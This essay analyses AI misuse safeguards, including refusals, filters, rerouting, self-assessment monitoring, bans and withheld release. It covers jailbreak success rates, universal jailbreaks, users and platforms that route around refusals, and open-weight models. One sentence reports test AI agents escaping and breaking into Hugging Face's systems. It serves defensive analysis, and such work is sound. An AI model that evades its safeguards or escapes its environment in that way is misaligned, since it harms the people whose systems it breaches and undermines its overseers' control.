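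Deterring the attacker may not be the defender's cheapest option. In the main illustration, both of the defender's speeds start at 1, and their product has to reach 4 to deter the attacker. If the defender spends nothing more, the attacker succeeds half of the time. The defender loses 8 for each unit of time that a break-in lasts. The defender's best choice depends on how much it costs to raise each speed by one unit.

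| Price of faster discovery and repair | Cheapest choice for the defender |
|---|---|
| Discovery costs 1 or less, or repair costs 0.25 or less | Spend enough to deter the attacker completely |
| Discovery costs at least 2 and repair at least 6 | Spend nothing more and accept the attacks |
| Anything in between | Improve one or both, while some attacks continue |

For example, if discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, the defender improves both a little. The attacker's chance of success falls from a half to a third, and the expected time the system spends compromised falls from 0.5 to about 0.2. Nobody has fitted these illustrative numbers to real attacks, so they are useful mainly for showing that a sensible defender may knowingly leave some attacks worthwhile for the attacker.

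The value of fast repair depends on what the attacker wants. In the model, a break-in that lasts half as long is worth half as much to the attacker. That may be true for someone sending spam, but not for someone who needs only a minute to copy a file or obtain one dangerous answer. Only faster discovery or a harder break-in will deter that person.

The model also has a single attacker whose motives the defender knows. In a mixed population, each person has their own v, r and c. Doubling the product of the two speeds deters people who would gain up to twice as much as those deterred before, but it still doesn't deter the people with the most to gain or the most skill. These few may also do most of the harm.

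The defender in the model counts only its own losses. If a company bears a tenth of the harm from a break-in and strangers bear the rest, the loss it counts falls from 8 in the illustration to 0.8. The company would then pay for full deterrence only if discovery cost 0.1 or less, or repair 0.025 or less. At prices between these limits and the original ones, full deterrence would be cheapest for everyone combined but not for the company, unless a court or regulator held it responsible for the harm to others.

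## Which AI safeguards act like signs and which like fences, and what do they stop?

An AI company's terms of use and its model's refusals work mostly like signs, while filters and withheld release work more like fences. Monitoring is more like a camera, which stops nothing at the time but can get someone banned later. None of these safeguards is complete. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, says testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined.

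### The layers in order

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its safeguards in enough detail to follow a request through them. Other companies use similar layers, although their strength varies widely. The table's entries are judgments based on how each layer works, not measurements.

| Layer | What it does | Whom it mainly stops |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of use | Inform | Unaware people, if they read them |
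| Refusal training | Informs, and blocks plain requests | Unaware, careless and many tempted people |
| Input and output filters | Block, and delay people who try again | Tempted people and some determined ones |
| Rerouting to a weaker model | Blocks the most capable help | The same people as a filter |
| Monitoring after the fact | Exposes | Nobody at first, then people who keep going |
| Account bans | Delay or exclude | People who can't easily come back |
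| Withheld release | Blocks | Nearly everyone without approval |

### Terms of use and refusals

Terms of use are like a sign in a beach car park, a long way from the hazard, because people accept them when they open an account, perhaps months before they ask for anything harmful. The terms probably change few people's behaviour directly, but they remove an excuse, which makes it easier for the company to close an account later.

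Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and Anthropic lists help with harmful illegal activities among the things Claude learns to decline. A refusal comes at the moment of the request, when a warning is most likely to work. An unaware person learns from it that they have asked for something dangerous. The refusal also withholds the answer, whereas a sign on a beach can't keep anyone out of the water. Someone who was only curious may then stop asking.

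Refusals are much less effective against people who have prepared. MediaPost describes a test in which Anthropic ran 10,000 computer-written jailbreak prompts (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts included many of the most effective attacks known at the time. With no filters in place, 86% succeeded, so the model's own refusals stopped only about one in seven. The 86% figure is a rough pass rate for determined people, and we can infer almost nothing from it about someone who simply types a harmful question.

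More capable models don't necessarily refuse more reliably. The UK AI Security Institute found almost no relationship between a model's score on a difficult science test and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was more capable than its predecessors on most tests, yet responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The written instructions that Anthropic gives the model on its own website improved the responses.

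### Filters

A filter is a separate program, usually called a classifier, that checks the request, the answer or both, and can stop the exchange. In the test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, adding filters cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to 4.4%, so the filters stopped about 95% of the attacks that had got past the refusals.

Running a careful filter on every exchange takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic now uses two stages. A lighter first stage screens everything, and a more accurate second stage checks only the exchanges the first one flags. Because a flag no longer means a refusal, many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage. In Fable 5.1, the first stage for cybersecurity is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it works.

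Two stages arranged like this don't protect as well as two layers that can each block an exchange alone, because both stages have to flag a harmful exchange before the system blocks it. Suppose a million exchanges include 1,000 harmful ones. The first stage flags 98% of the harmful exchanges and 5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage blocks 95% of the harmful exchanges it receives and 1% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, 69 harmful exchanges get through and the system blocks about 500 harmless ones. If either stage could block an exchange by itself, only one harmful exchange would get through, but the system would also block more than 50,000 harmless ones. Anthropic has accepted some extra misses in return for far fewer wrongful refusals, which is probably the right choice for a public product.

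*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on this design, found that probes pick up signals that separate classifiers miss, so combining the two can still resist attacks better than using either one alone. The same principle applies to choosing layers that stop different people.

Which tasks a filter blocks also affects whom it stops. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in a program's source code but not in the compiled version that customers run. Defenders normally have the source code and many attackers don't, so this fence is more likely to stop attackers, though it also inconveniences some honest researchers.

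Many test results for filters come from artificial data, so they need careful reading. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an early filter for questions about nuclear weapons detected 94.8% of harmful queries with no false positives, but the test used computer-written examples. Real users may phrase things in ways the test's writers didn't think of. Other results cover a single known attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new filter blocks one jailbreak technique, which had prompted US export controls, in over 99% of cases. That is a good fix, but the result gives little indication of how the filter would perform against an attack nobody has reported yet.

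### Rerouting to a weaker model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added a safeguard between refusal and a full answer. If filters flag a query on certain topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and the company had deliberately set the filters to catch some harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% but still barred work such as virology and toxicology.

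Rerouting reduces how much help people get if they get through, whereas most other layers reduce how many get through. On cybersecurity tests, the filters fired so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gave attackers no extra help in this area. That conclusion holds for requests the filters detect.

The weaker model can still be dangerous. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including some by suspected state-sponsored groups. Nearly all of them used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Rerouting therefore sends a flagged attacker to a kind of model that attackers had already found useful, so how much rerouting protects people depends on that model's own safeguards.

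Fable also had a safeguard, hidden from users, that made the model less effective at helping to develop rival large language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and describes widespread anger when people found out. A hidden barrier can't deter anyone, but it denies a determined person the feedback they would need to work out why an attempt failed. The drawback is that honest users can't tell a deliberately worse answer from an ordinary mistake.

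### Monitoring after the fact

Monitoring lets the user keep the answer but may reveal what they did with it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) described a method that Anthropic had been using since June. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation. This takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more words.

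On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The false-positive rate was 1%.

These percentages measure agreement with a stronger classifier, not the share of all misuse caught. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 700 of them. If self-assessment flags 78% of those, it catches 546. Nobody has checked the other 300, so it might catch all of them or none, and its detection rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 85%.

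Self-assessment may be more or less accurate than the agreement figure suggests. Zhang and colleagues say that it revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. The stronger classifier will also sometimes flag a harmless conversation, and self-assessment is then right to disagree. But two classifiers built on similar models may miss the same misuse, and their agreement wouldn't reveal it. A better test would have people review a random sample of conversations, including many that neither classifier had flagged. Misuse is rare, so the sample would have to be very large.

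A 1% false-positive rate also produces many false alarms. If the stronger classifier would flag 1,000 of a million conversations, self-assessment would flag 780 of those and about 9,990 others, or roughly 13 false alarms for each match. That would be too many for a filter that blocked people, but it is workable for a monitor because reviewers can start with the conversations Claude rated most urgent, where agreement was also highest.

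O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, makes the more basic objection that self-assessment leaves the model to guard itself. That is a good reason to keep independent filters, as O'Shei recommends, but not to drop self-assessment, which Anthropic describes as one additional layer. The published percentages don't show how serious the problem is, because they cover flagged conversations in general. To judge that, we need to know how often self-assessment flags a conversation in which a jailbreak has just worked.

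Monitoring suits harm that takes many conversations. If a monitor had an independent 60% chance of catching each harmful conversation, it would catch someone who had five of them 99% of the time, but someone who needed only one would escape 40% of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a person who has disguised their purpose once can probably do so again.

Some misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests that each seem harmless. This monitoring is difficult when a business customer's contract stops the AI company from keeping the customer's conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system, in public testing since November 2026, that looks for such patterns while the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage.

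### Bans and withheld release

A ban shuts out a person whom the monitor has caught, who could otherwise carry on. How long it keeps them out depends on how hard it is to open a new account, and identity checks are partly meant to make that harder.

Of these layers, withholding release comes closest to removing the hazard. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two forms of Anthropic's most capable model. Anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos, which is the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed. A determined person without approval would have to deceive the people who vet applicants or find help inside an approved organisation, because rewording a request can't get them into Mythos.

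Anthropic's misuse report is encouraging but weak evidence that this works. Only one of its cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, and that case was about copying the model's abilities. But Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three of the nine months that the report covers. The report also describes only operations that Anthropic detected, and the company says it chose the most notable ones.

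The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large international group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term "defence-in-depth" for combining several safeguards to make AI systems more robust, even though each safeguard has weaknesses. Anthropic relied on layered safeguards to justify releasing a more dangerous model in May 2025, and acknowledged that their effectiveness could change as attackers and defenders adapted.

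The advice is sound, but counting layers exaggerates the protection. Refusals and self-assessment depend on the same model, and bans depend on monitoring, because a company can't ban someone it hasn't noticed. Filters and withheld release depend least on the other safeguards.

### Measuring strength in hours

Testers nearly always get past a model's safeguards eventually, so a pass-or-fail test would make every system look the same. Instead, they measure how long an expert takes to succeed. The expert is usually looking for a universal jailbreak, a single way around the safeguards that works for many harmful requests.

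The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find an attack that worked on the first system and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to find one for the second. The two attacks performed similarly once found. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer, but it gives no measurement.

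Companies defend against biological misuse better than against most other kinds, and the Institute often found it much easier to get models to answer other harmful requests. It also notes that getting an answer doesn't show that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it. Each figure comes from one system and a small number of experts, so the 40-fold difference is better evidence that safeguards have improved than of how fast they improve in general.

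The results from 2026 are harder to compare. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports over 1,700 hours of attacks on Anthropic's newer filters, in which no single attack obtained detailed answers to all eight target questions. If successes came at a steady rate, this would mean, with 95% confidence, no more than about one per 570 hours. But an attack that answered several of the questions would still count as a failure, and some people might need only one answer.

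In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes expert hours a weaker measure, because a computer can keep trying without the expert. The money spent or the number of attempts would be more informative. The Institute doesn't appear to have published newer figures comparable to the 10 minutes and 7 hours.

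Anthropic reports in its September system card that its tests suggest getting past the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult, though not impossible", and that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is useful as the developer's view, but an outsider can't use it to estimate risk.

### From hours to risk

How much protection seven hours provides depends on who is attacking and how much time they have. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how a developer could work this out. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. The paper's example concerns an imaginary company and covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

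Specialists first write a set of requests that represent what a novice would need to ask. A red team, a group paid to attack the system, then tries to get those requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered after a given time.

Account bans would constantly interrupt the testers, so the company measures the effect of bans separately. It tells testers when they would have lost their account and adds time to their score. A second team works out how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks.

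Next, the company estimates three things without any safeguards: how long novices are willing to keep trying, how likely they are to succeed in that time with no AI, and how likely they are to succeed with an unprotected model. The safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If a novice would have reached a certain point after 30 days with the unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, they now reach it after 90. The final estimate is:

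added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (average chance of success with the safeguarded model − average chance with no AI)

The invented figures in this table show how it works, assuming that a novice spends two more days getting past safeguards for every day of useful help.

| Time a novice will spend | Share of novices | Success with no AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with safeguarded AI |
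|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 60% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 90 days | 30% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 180 days | 10% | 3% | 20% | 6% |
| Average | | 0.6% | 6.2% | 1.2% |

With the safeguards, a novice with 90 days gets only 30 days of useful help, so their chance of success falls from 10% to 2%. With 10 attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, the unprotected model adds $56 million a year to the expected damage and the safeguarded model adds $6 million. A company with a limit of $10 million could release only the safeguarded model. The safeguards stop everyone in the least patient group. The most patient tenth of novices account for half of the remaining successes, up from a third without safeguards.

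The example turns out differently if the two extra days don't recur. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak has to do the work only once and can then ask as much as they like. Suppose a novice needs 140 hours to find one, or about 18 working days, which is 20 times as long as the Institute's expert took. The 30-day novices would still fail, because they would have less than two weeks left. But the 90-day novices would have 72 days of full help, and most of the danger of the unprotected model would return.

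A safety case of this kind therefore depends heavily on how quickly the company finds and closes jailbreaks, because after each repair the attacker has to work to find another. Clymer and colleagues' imaginary company pays rewards for reported jailbreaks and updates its safeguards every 24 hours. It also keeps its red team working after release and promises to fix the problem or restrict access within a month if the estimated risk approaches the limit.

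Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that nobody could fix. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices who had just gained full access still needed time to use it. This reasoning doesn't show that a month is fast enough to prevent harm that takes only a few days or a few answers, and they leave that case as an open problem.

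Several steps also rest on expert judgment. The testers have to be more skilled than the average novice, their requests have to be representative, and the AI model has to behave the same in tests as in use. The calculation assumes that AI affects only how long an attempt takes, and that safeguards don't change how many people try. The second assumption is probably cautious, since some people would give up at the first refusal. The calculation leaves out skilled groups with state backing, although Anthropic's misuse report shows that such groups use AI systems.

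Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It may be most useful for showing developers which numbers they lack, such as hours of expert effort and the patience of would-be attackers, which nobody has measured well.

### What about ordinary users?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were paid to break in. It describes determined actors fairly well, but we can learn little from it about the far larger number of people who are unaware, careless or tempted. No published study appears to have measured how many casual users give up after a refusal, how many rephrase the request and how many go elsewhere.

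The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the closest thing to a test without the fence, which here is the filters. Anthropic found no clearly concerning misuse in those exchanges. This suggests that hardly anyone in that group wanted to misuse the model, so the result can't show how well filters stop people who do. Contractors also don't represent the public well, because they use the model for work and their employer presumably knows who they are. The number of exchanges overstates the strength of the evidence, since each contractor probably accounted for many of them.

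Earlier trials of warnings give a rough idea of how well refusals might work. Messages about the law stopped about a third of people who had clicked on a dubious advertisement, and most Pornhub sessions that triggered one warning never triggered another. A refusal should work at least as well on similar people, because it both warns them and withholds what they asked for. But asking again takes seconds, and someone who thinks the model misunderstood an innocent question has good reason to try.

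AI companies can measure deterrence much more easily than the authorities at Maho Beach, where nobody knows how many people read the sign and turned back. A company often has a record of each refusal and what the person typed next. It could publish the share of people who stop after one refusal for each kind of request, and have reviewers check a sample to see how many had meant any harm. It could also show users randomly assigned wordings of a refusal and compare the results, as OpenAI could with its warnings about child abuse.

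## What happens when determined users can retry, share or switch to another AI model?

Determined users of AI models can retry within seconds, copy one another's methods and switch to another company's model. People who climb fences can rarely do any of this as easily. But a company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a weakness for every user at once, and it can ban people. It can do neither with a model that anyone can download. Safeguards therefore mostly delay determined users, and how much the delay helps depends on what defenders do in that time.

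### Where the comparison with fences fails

Climbing a fence means going there in person, and each attempt takes effort and risks an encounter with a guard, whereas a program can send an AI model thousands of requests unattended. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half of the time when they had 10 attempts. At that rate, at least one of 50 independent attempts would succeed 97% of the time. The update gives this figure alongside results on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads, so it may not hold for people who ask for dangerous information directly.

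A way past an AI safeguard can be a piece of text that anyone can copy, whereas a hole in a fence helps only people who can get to that fence. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of finding a way past the safeguard in a given month and keep their discoveries to themselves, an average of one person a month gets through. If they share everything, there is a 63% chance each month that somebody finds a way and all 1,000 can use it, so an average of 632 people a month get through. When people share methods, the best attacker's skill matters much more than the typical attacker's.

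Whole methods spread in the same way. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out cyberattacks with little human involvement. By September 2026, the company had found the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated, including individuals working alone. Software that anyone can download for free now reproduces much of that approach.

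A visitor who holds the fence at Maho mainly risks their own safety, but someone who uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers harms other people, who may never have used AI. The company that runs the model may not see that harm. Anthropic says that it can often detect a propaganda campaign while people are still preparing it, but can no longer observe it once it goes live.

AI companies can repair their safeguards more easily than owners can repair fences. Fixing Queensland's pool gates required a visit to each pool, but a company that runs its own model can update a filter once and protect every later conversation. A bypass method that 1,000 people share is also easier to discover than one that a single person keeps secret. If the company blocks the shared method after a day, its users have had 1,000 person-days of access in total, compared with 365 for someone who keeps a secret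 method for a year. The shared method is worse if a day is long enough to do serious harm, but the secret one may be worse if the harm takes months of work.

Shutting users out is less dependable. In May 2026, Anthropic banned accounts linked to a platform that gave researchers covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it, but the operator regained access within days. A French-speaking activist ran a hacking campaign for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Blocking a stolen key also cuts off the customer who owns it, and the thief may have other keys.

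### Who are the determined users?

Anthropic's September report describes people and groups ranging from intelligence services to individuals with a political grievance. One group, whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage, went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Criminals connected with the extortion group ShinyHunters stole data from companies and demanded money to keep it private. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas on those apps talked to at least 25,000 people.

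Some of the most ambitious projects involved very few people. The French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, got into at least 14 of 42 targets. A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali's capital, used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the country's intelligence service. Anthropic concluded that an operation's sophistication is no longer evidence of who is behind it. This complicates safety cases that estimate the risk from novices and leave out skilled groups, because a novice with a capable model may be able to do work that once took a team.

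A determined user isn't necessarily malicious. Anthropic's five cases of possible biological misuse all involved working scientists. They, or the resellers who served them, tried to get round the company's restrictions, but Anthropic doesn't assert that the scientists intended harm. Their research could help people develop vaccines and medicines, but some of it could also help make a virus or toxin more dangerous.

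Users who get help from a model can still fail. A weapons group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, but the test appears to have failed. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that produced comments and cartoons about American data centres and tariffs. Most of the posts attracted little or no visible response. Anthropic found the same for most of the propaganda it uncovered, although state radio and television broadcast some of it to real audiences.

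These reports count only the people the companies caught, so they can understate the share of determined users who are careful. Suppose 100 careless operators and 100 careful ones misuse a model, and the company detects 60% of the careless and 6% of the careful. Its report would describe 66 operators, and only 6 of them (9%) would be careful, even though half of all the operators were. Anthropic makes a related point about biology, saying that openly stated malicious intent is often a sign of an unsophisticated user.

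A company is even less likely to learn about people who use someone else's model. One Chinese strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese models that the operators run on their own machines, and OpenAI could not tell why the two Chinese groups had used ChatGPT instead. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). If attackers run the model behind such agents on their own computers, no AI company can review their conversations or ban their accounts.

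### Switching to another model

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that the cost of defeating safeguards differs more than a hundredfold between leading models. Someone refused by one model may therefore do better to try another than to keep working on the first.

The covert platform that Anthropic banned in May made this switch automatic. It served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. Its developers saw Claude's refusals as a problem for their customers, so they had the platform send sensitive requests to a competitor's model. Researchers did not have to look for a substitute or even know that Claude would have refused, so the search time in the earlier displacement model was close to zero. Claude's filters had blocked the requests that first drew Anthropic's attention, which concerned making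 the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system, but the research continued.

Another case had a better outcome. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all the conversations took place on two of Anthropic's weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies, and much less help than a stronger model would have given. Anthropic has an interest in saying its safeguards worked, but the estimate is plausible because neither model could do expert-level biology.

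Switching therefore doesn't make a safeguard worthless if the substitute is worse. Against people who switch, the harm it prevents is:

harm prevented = attempts × damage per success × (chance of success with this model unprotected − chance with the best available substitute)

In the earlier example of a safety case, safeguards cut novices' average chance of success from 6.2% to 1.2%, which prevented $50 million of expected damage a year. Now suppose that an unprotected rival model gives the same people a 4% chance, and that everyone blocked by the safeguards switches to it. The safeguards then prevent only $22 million a year. If the rival becomes as helpful as the original model would be without safeguards, the safeguards prevent no damage from people willing to switch.

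The calculation also shows that one company's safeguards do little to stop determined users while another company's equally capable model is unprotected. The safeguards may still stop people who use only the protected model and don't care enough to look for another.

Some people use several models for reasons other than avoiding a refusal. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a smaller model to suggest replies for its human workers and another to make pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the company was increasingly catching people who used more than one model, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) added that they may use different models at different stages of their work. These reports show that such people can switch models easily, but they don't show how often safeguards cause them to switch.

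Companies can make switching harder by sharing information about misuse. *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (Axios, 2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had previously banned the same person or group that Anthropic had recently flagged. Anthropic also says it shared its findings about the covert platform with the other affected AI companies. Such sharing works only with companies that control access to their models.

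### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately and alter it. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, explains that developers can't impose filters, monitoring or bans on people who run their own copies, because these safeguards all require control over access. It adds that refusal training stays in the model, but people with the weights can often reverse it easily, and that the developer can't recall or repair the copies.

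The Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that the company also added screening, monitoring and refusal training, but that critics expected these to be harder to enforce once people could download the model. The delay was probably more dependable, because people couldn't alter the model before they could download it.

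Open-weight models limit what any one company's safeguards can achieve, but the best of them still lag behind the best closed models. Several groups have estimated this lag by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 tests | Hacking ability | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability | 4–7 months |
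| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |

The October estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. AISI's July estimate is a range because the leading open model was about 4 months behind on separate hacking tasks and nearly 7 months behind on simulated attacks with many steps, which require longer planning. Nobody was defending the simulated networks, so the results don't show how well any of the models would do against an alert security team.

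A gap of a few months can still matter a great deal. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, judged that the open model GLM-5.2 was significantly less capable of hacking than the strongest closed American models. In July 2026, the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, another open model from China, on 41 hacking tasks. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable closed models, tested with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

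That reassurance lasted only until December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's successor had matched Claude Mythos 5 in three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to approved organisations in June, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights became public in November. By this measure, restricting access to Mythos 5 kept its level of hacking ability from the general public for about five months. According to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42 to run.

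Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. They may both be right about different defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack, which few hospitals could do.

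### Is friction still worth having?

Safeguards can be worthwhile even if every determined person can find an unprotected model. Miessler (2026) points out in *Why Don't We Put Handguns in the Convenience Aisle?* that handguns and fentanyl are available all over the world, but grocery shops don't sell them beside the sweets. He wants some friction between a harmful impulse and the act, and says that popular models should decline to help and ask what is wrong. He accepts that models without these limits will exist, but doesn't want them to be the norm for billions of people.

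The evidence on bridges and medicines supports this argument for people acting on a brief impulse, but not for those who have a substitute at hand or plan for months. Someone in a crisis who gets a refusal and an offer to talk may never open another model. Miessler also wants open models to be as good as closed ones, so that poorer people don't have to use worse AI. This is compatible with his case for friction, which relies on what most people use by default, but equally good open models would remove the gap in ability that currently holds back determined users.

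### Safeguards as a way to buy time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Toner accepts that AI could help people carry out catastrophic attacks, but rejects trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of their hands indefinitely. Toner notes that training the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, but matching a given level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid, gets rapidly cheaper once somebody has reached it.

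She compares the problem to a world where bomb-makers need less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few large facilities. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed level of AI ability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective as more people became able to reach it.

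Toner instead proposes using what she calls an adaptation buffer, the period between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. Governments and companies could use this time to screen orders for synthetic DNA, prepare to make vaccines quickly or help power and water suppliers improve their security. She supports modest delays to open releases because they lengthen the buffer, and better forecasting because it lets this work start earlier. But she warns that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very fast.

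AISI similarly describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders. Defenders with access to the best closed systems can use them to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as capable. Small organisations without that access gain less. Z.ai raised this objection, arguing that advanced security tools should also be available to small security teams and open-source software developers.

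### Resilience outside the model

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan mainly favor resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. They argue that restricting access to AI gains a few months at most and relies on a single chokepoint, so one technical advance that made models much cheaper to train would defeat the restriction and leave society unprepared. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

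Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. When the internet let malicious software spread around the world, people responded with safer browsers, faster updates and payments for reported flaws. Tools that search for flaws automatically have been free for years, and defenders came to rely on them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the change was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

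Resilience works whichever model the attacker used. A repaired flaw stays closed to someone with an open-weight model, a stolen account or no AI at all. Many of these measures also bring back the friction that software lacks. A person can copy a jailbreak in a second, but getting access to a laboratory takes longer, and a supplier that screens DNA orders can question the buyer before shipping anything. Determined people may still get past such checks, but each attempt takes time and exposes them to someone who can report it.

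Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the weakness of resilience, which is that it needs action from many more organisations than a restriction on a few AI companies does, and the US government has a poor record of coordinating them. They also accept that restricting access might help in the short run, so their practical disagreement with Toner is small. All three doubt that restrictions can last and want defenders to prepare.

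### What is a delay worth?

On a bridge, a delay helps because the intention to act may pass. A state intelligence service is unlikely to lose interest in five months, so a delay protects people from it only if the targets become harder to attack in the meantime. The half-life formula used earlier for intentions can describe this if the half-life is the time defenders need to fix half of the remaining weaknesses:

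share of weaknesses still open = 2^(−(delay − time before work starts) ÷ half-life)

The table applies the formula to three kinds of defender, with invented half-lives.

| Time to fix half of the weaknesses | 5-month delay, work starts at once | 5-month delay, work starts after 3 months | 10-month delay, work starts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% | 25% | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 56% | 79% | 31% |
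| 2 years | 87% | 94% | 75% |

A five-month delay greatly helps a software company that fixes flaws within weeks, but it does little for a hospital that replaces its equipment once a decade. For the slowest defender, doubling the delay cuts the share of flaws still open from 87% to 75%. Keeping the delay at five months but helping that defender work as fast as the middle one cuts the share to 56%. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on resilience, although even a fast defender needs some delay in which to act.

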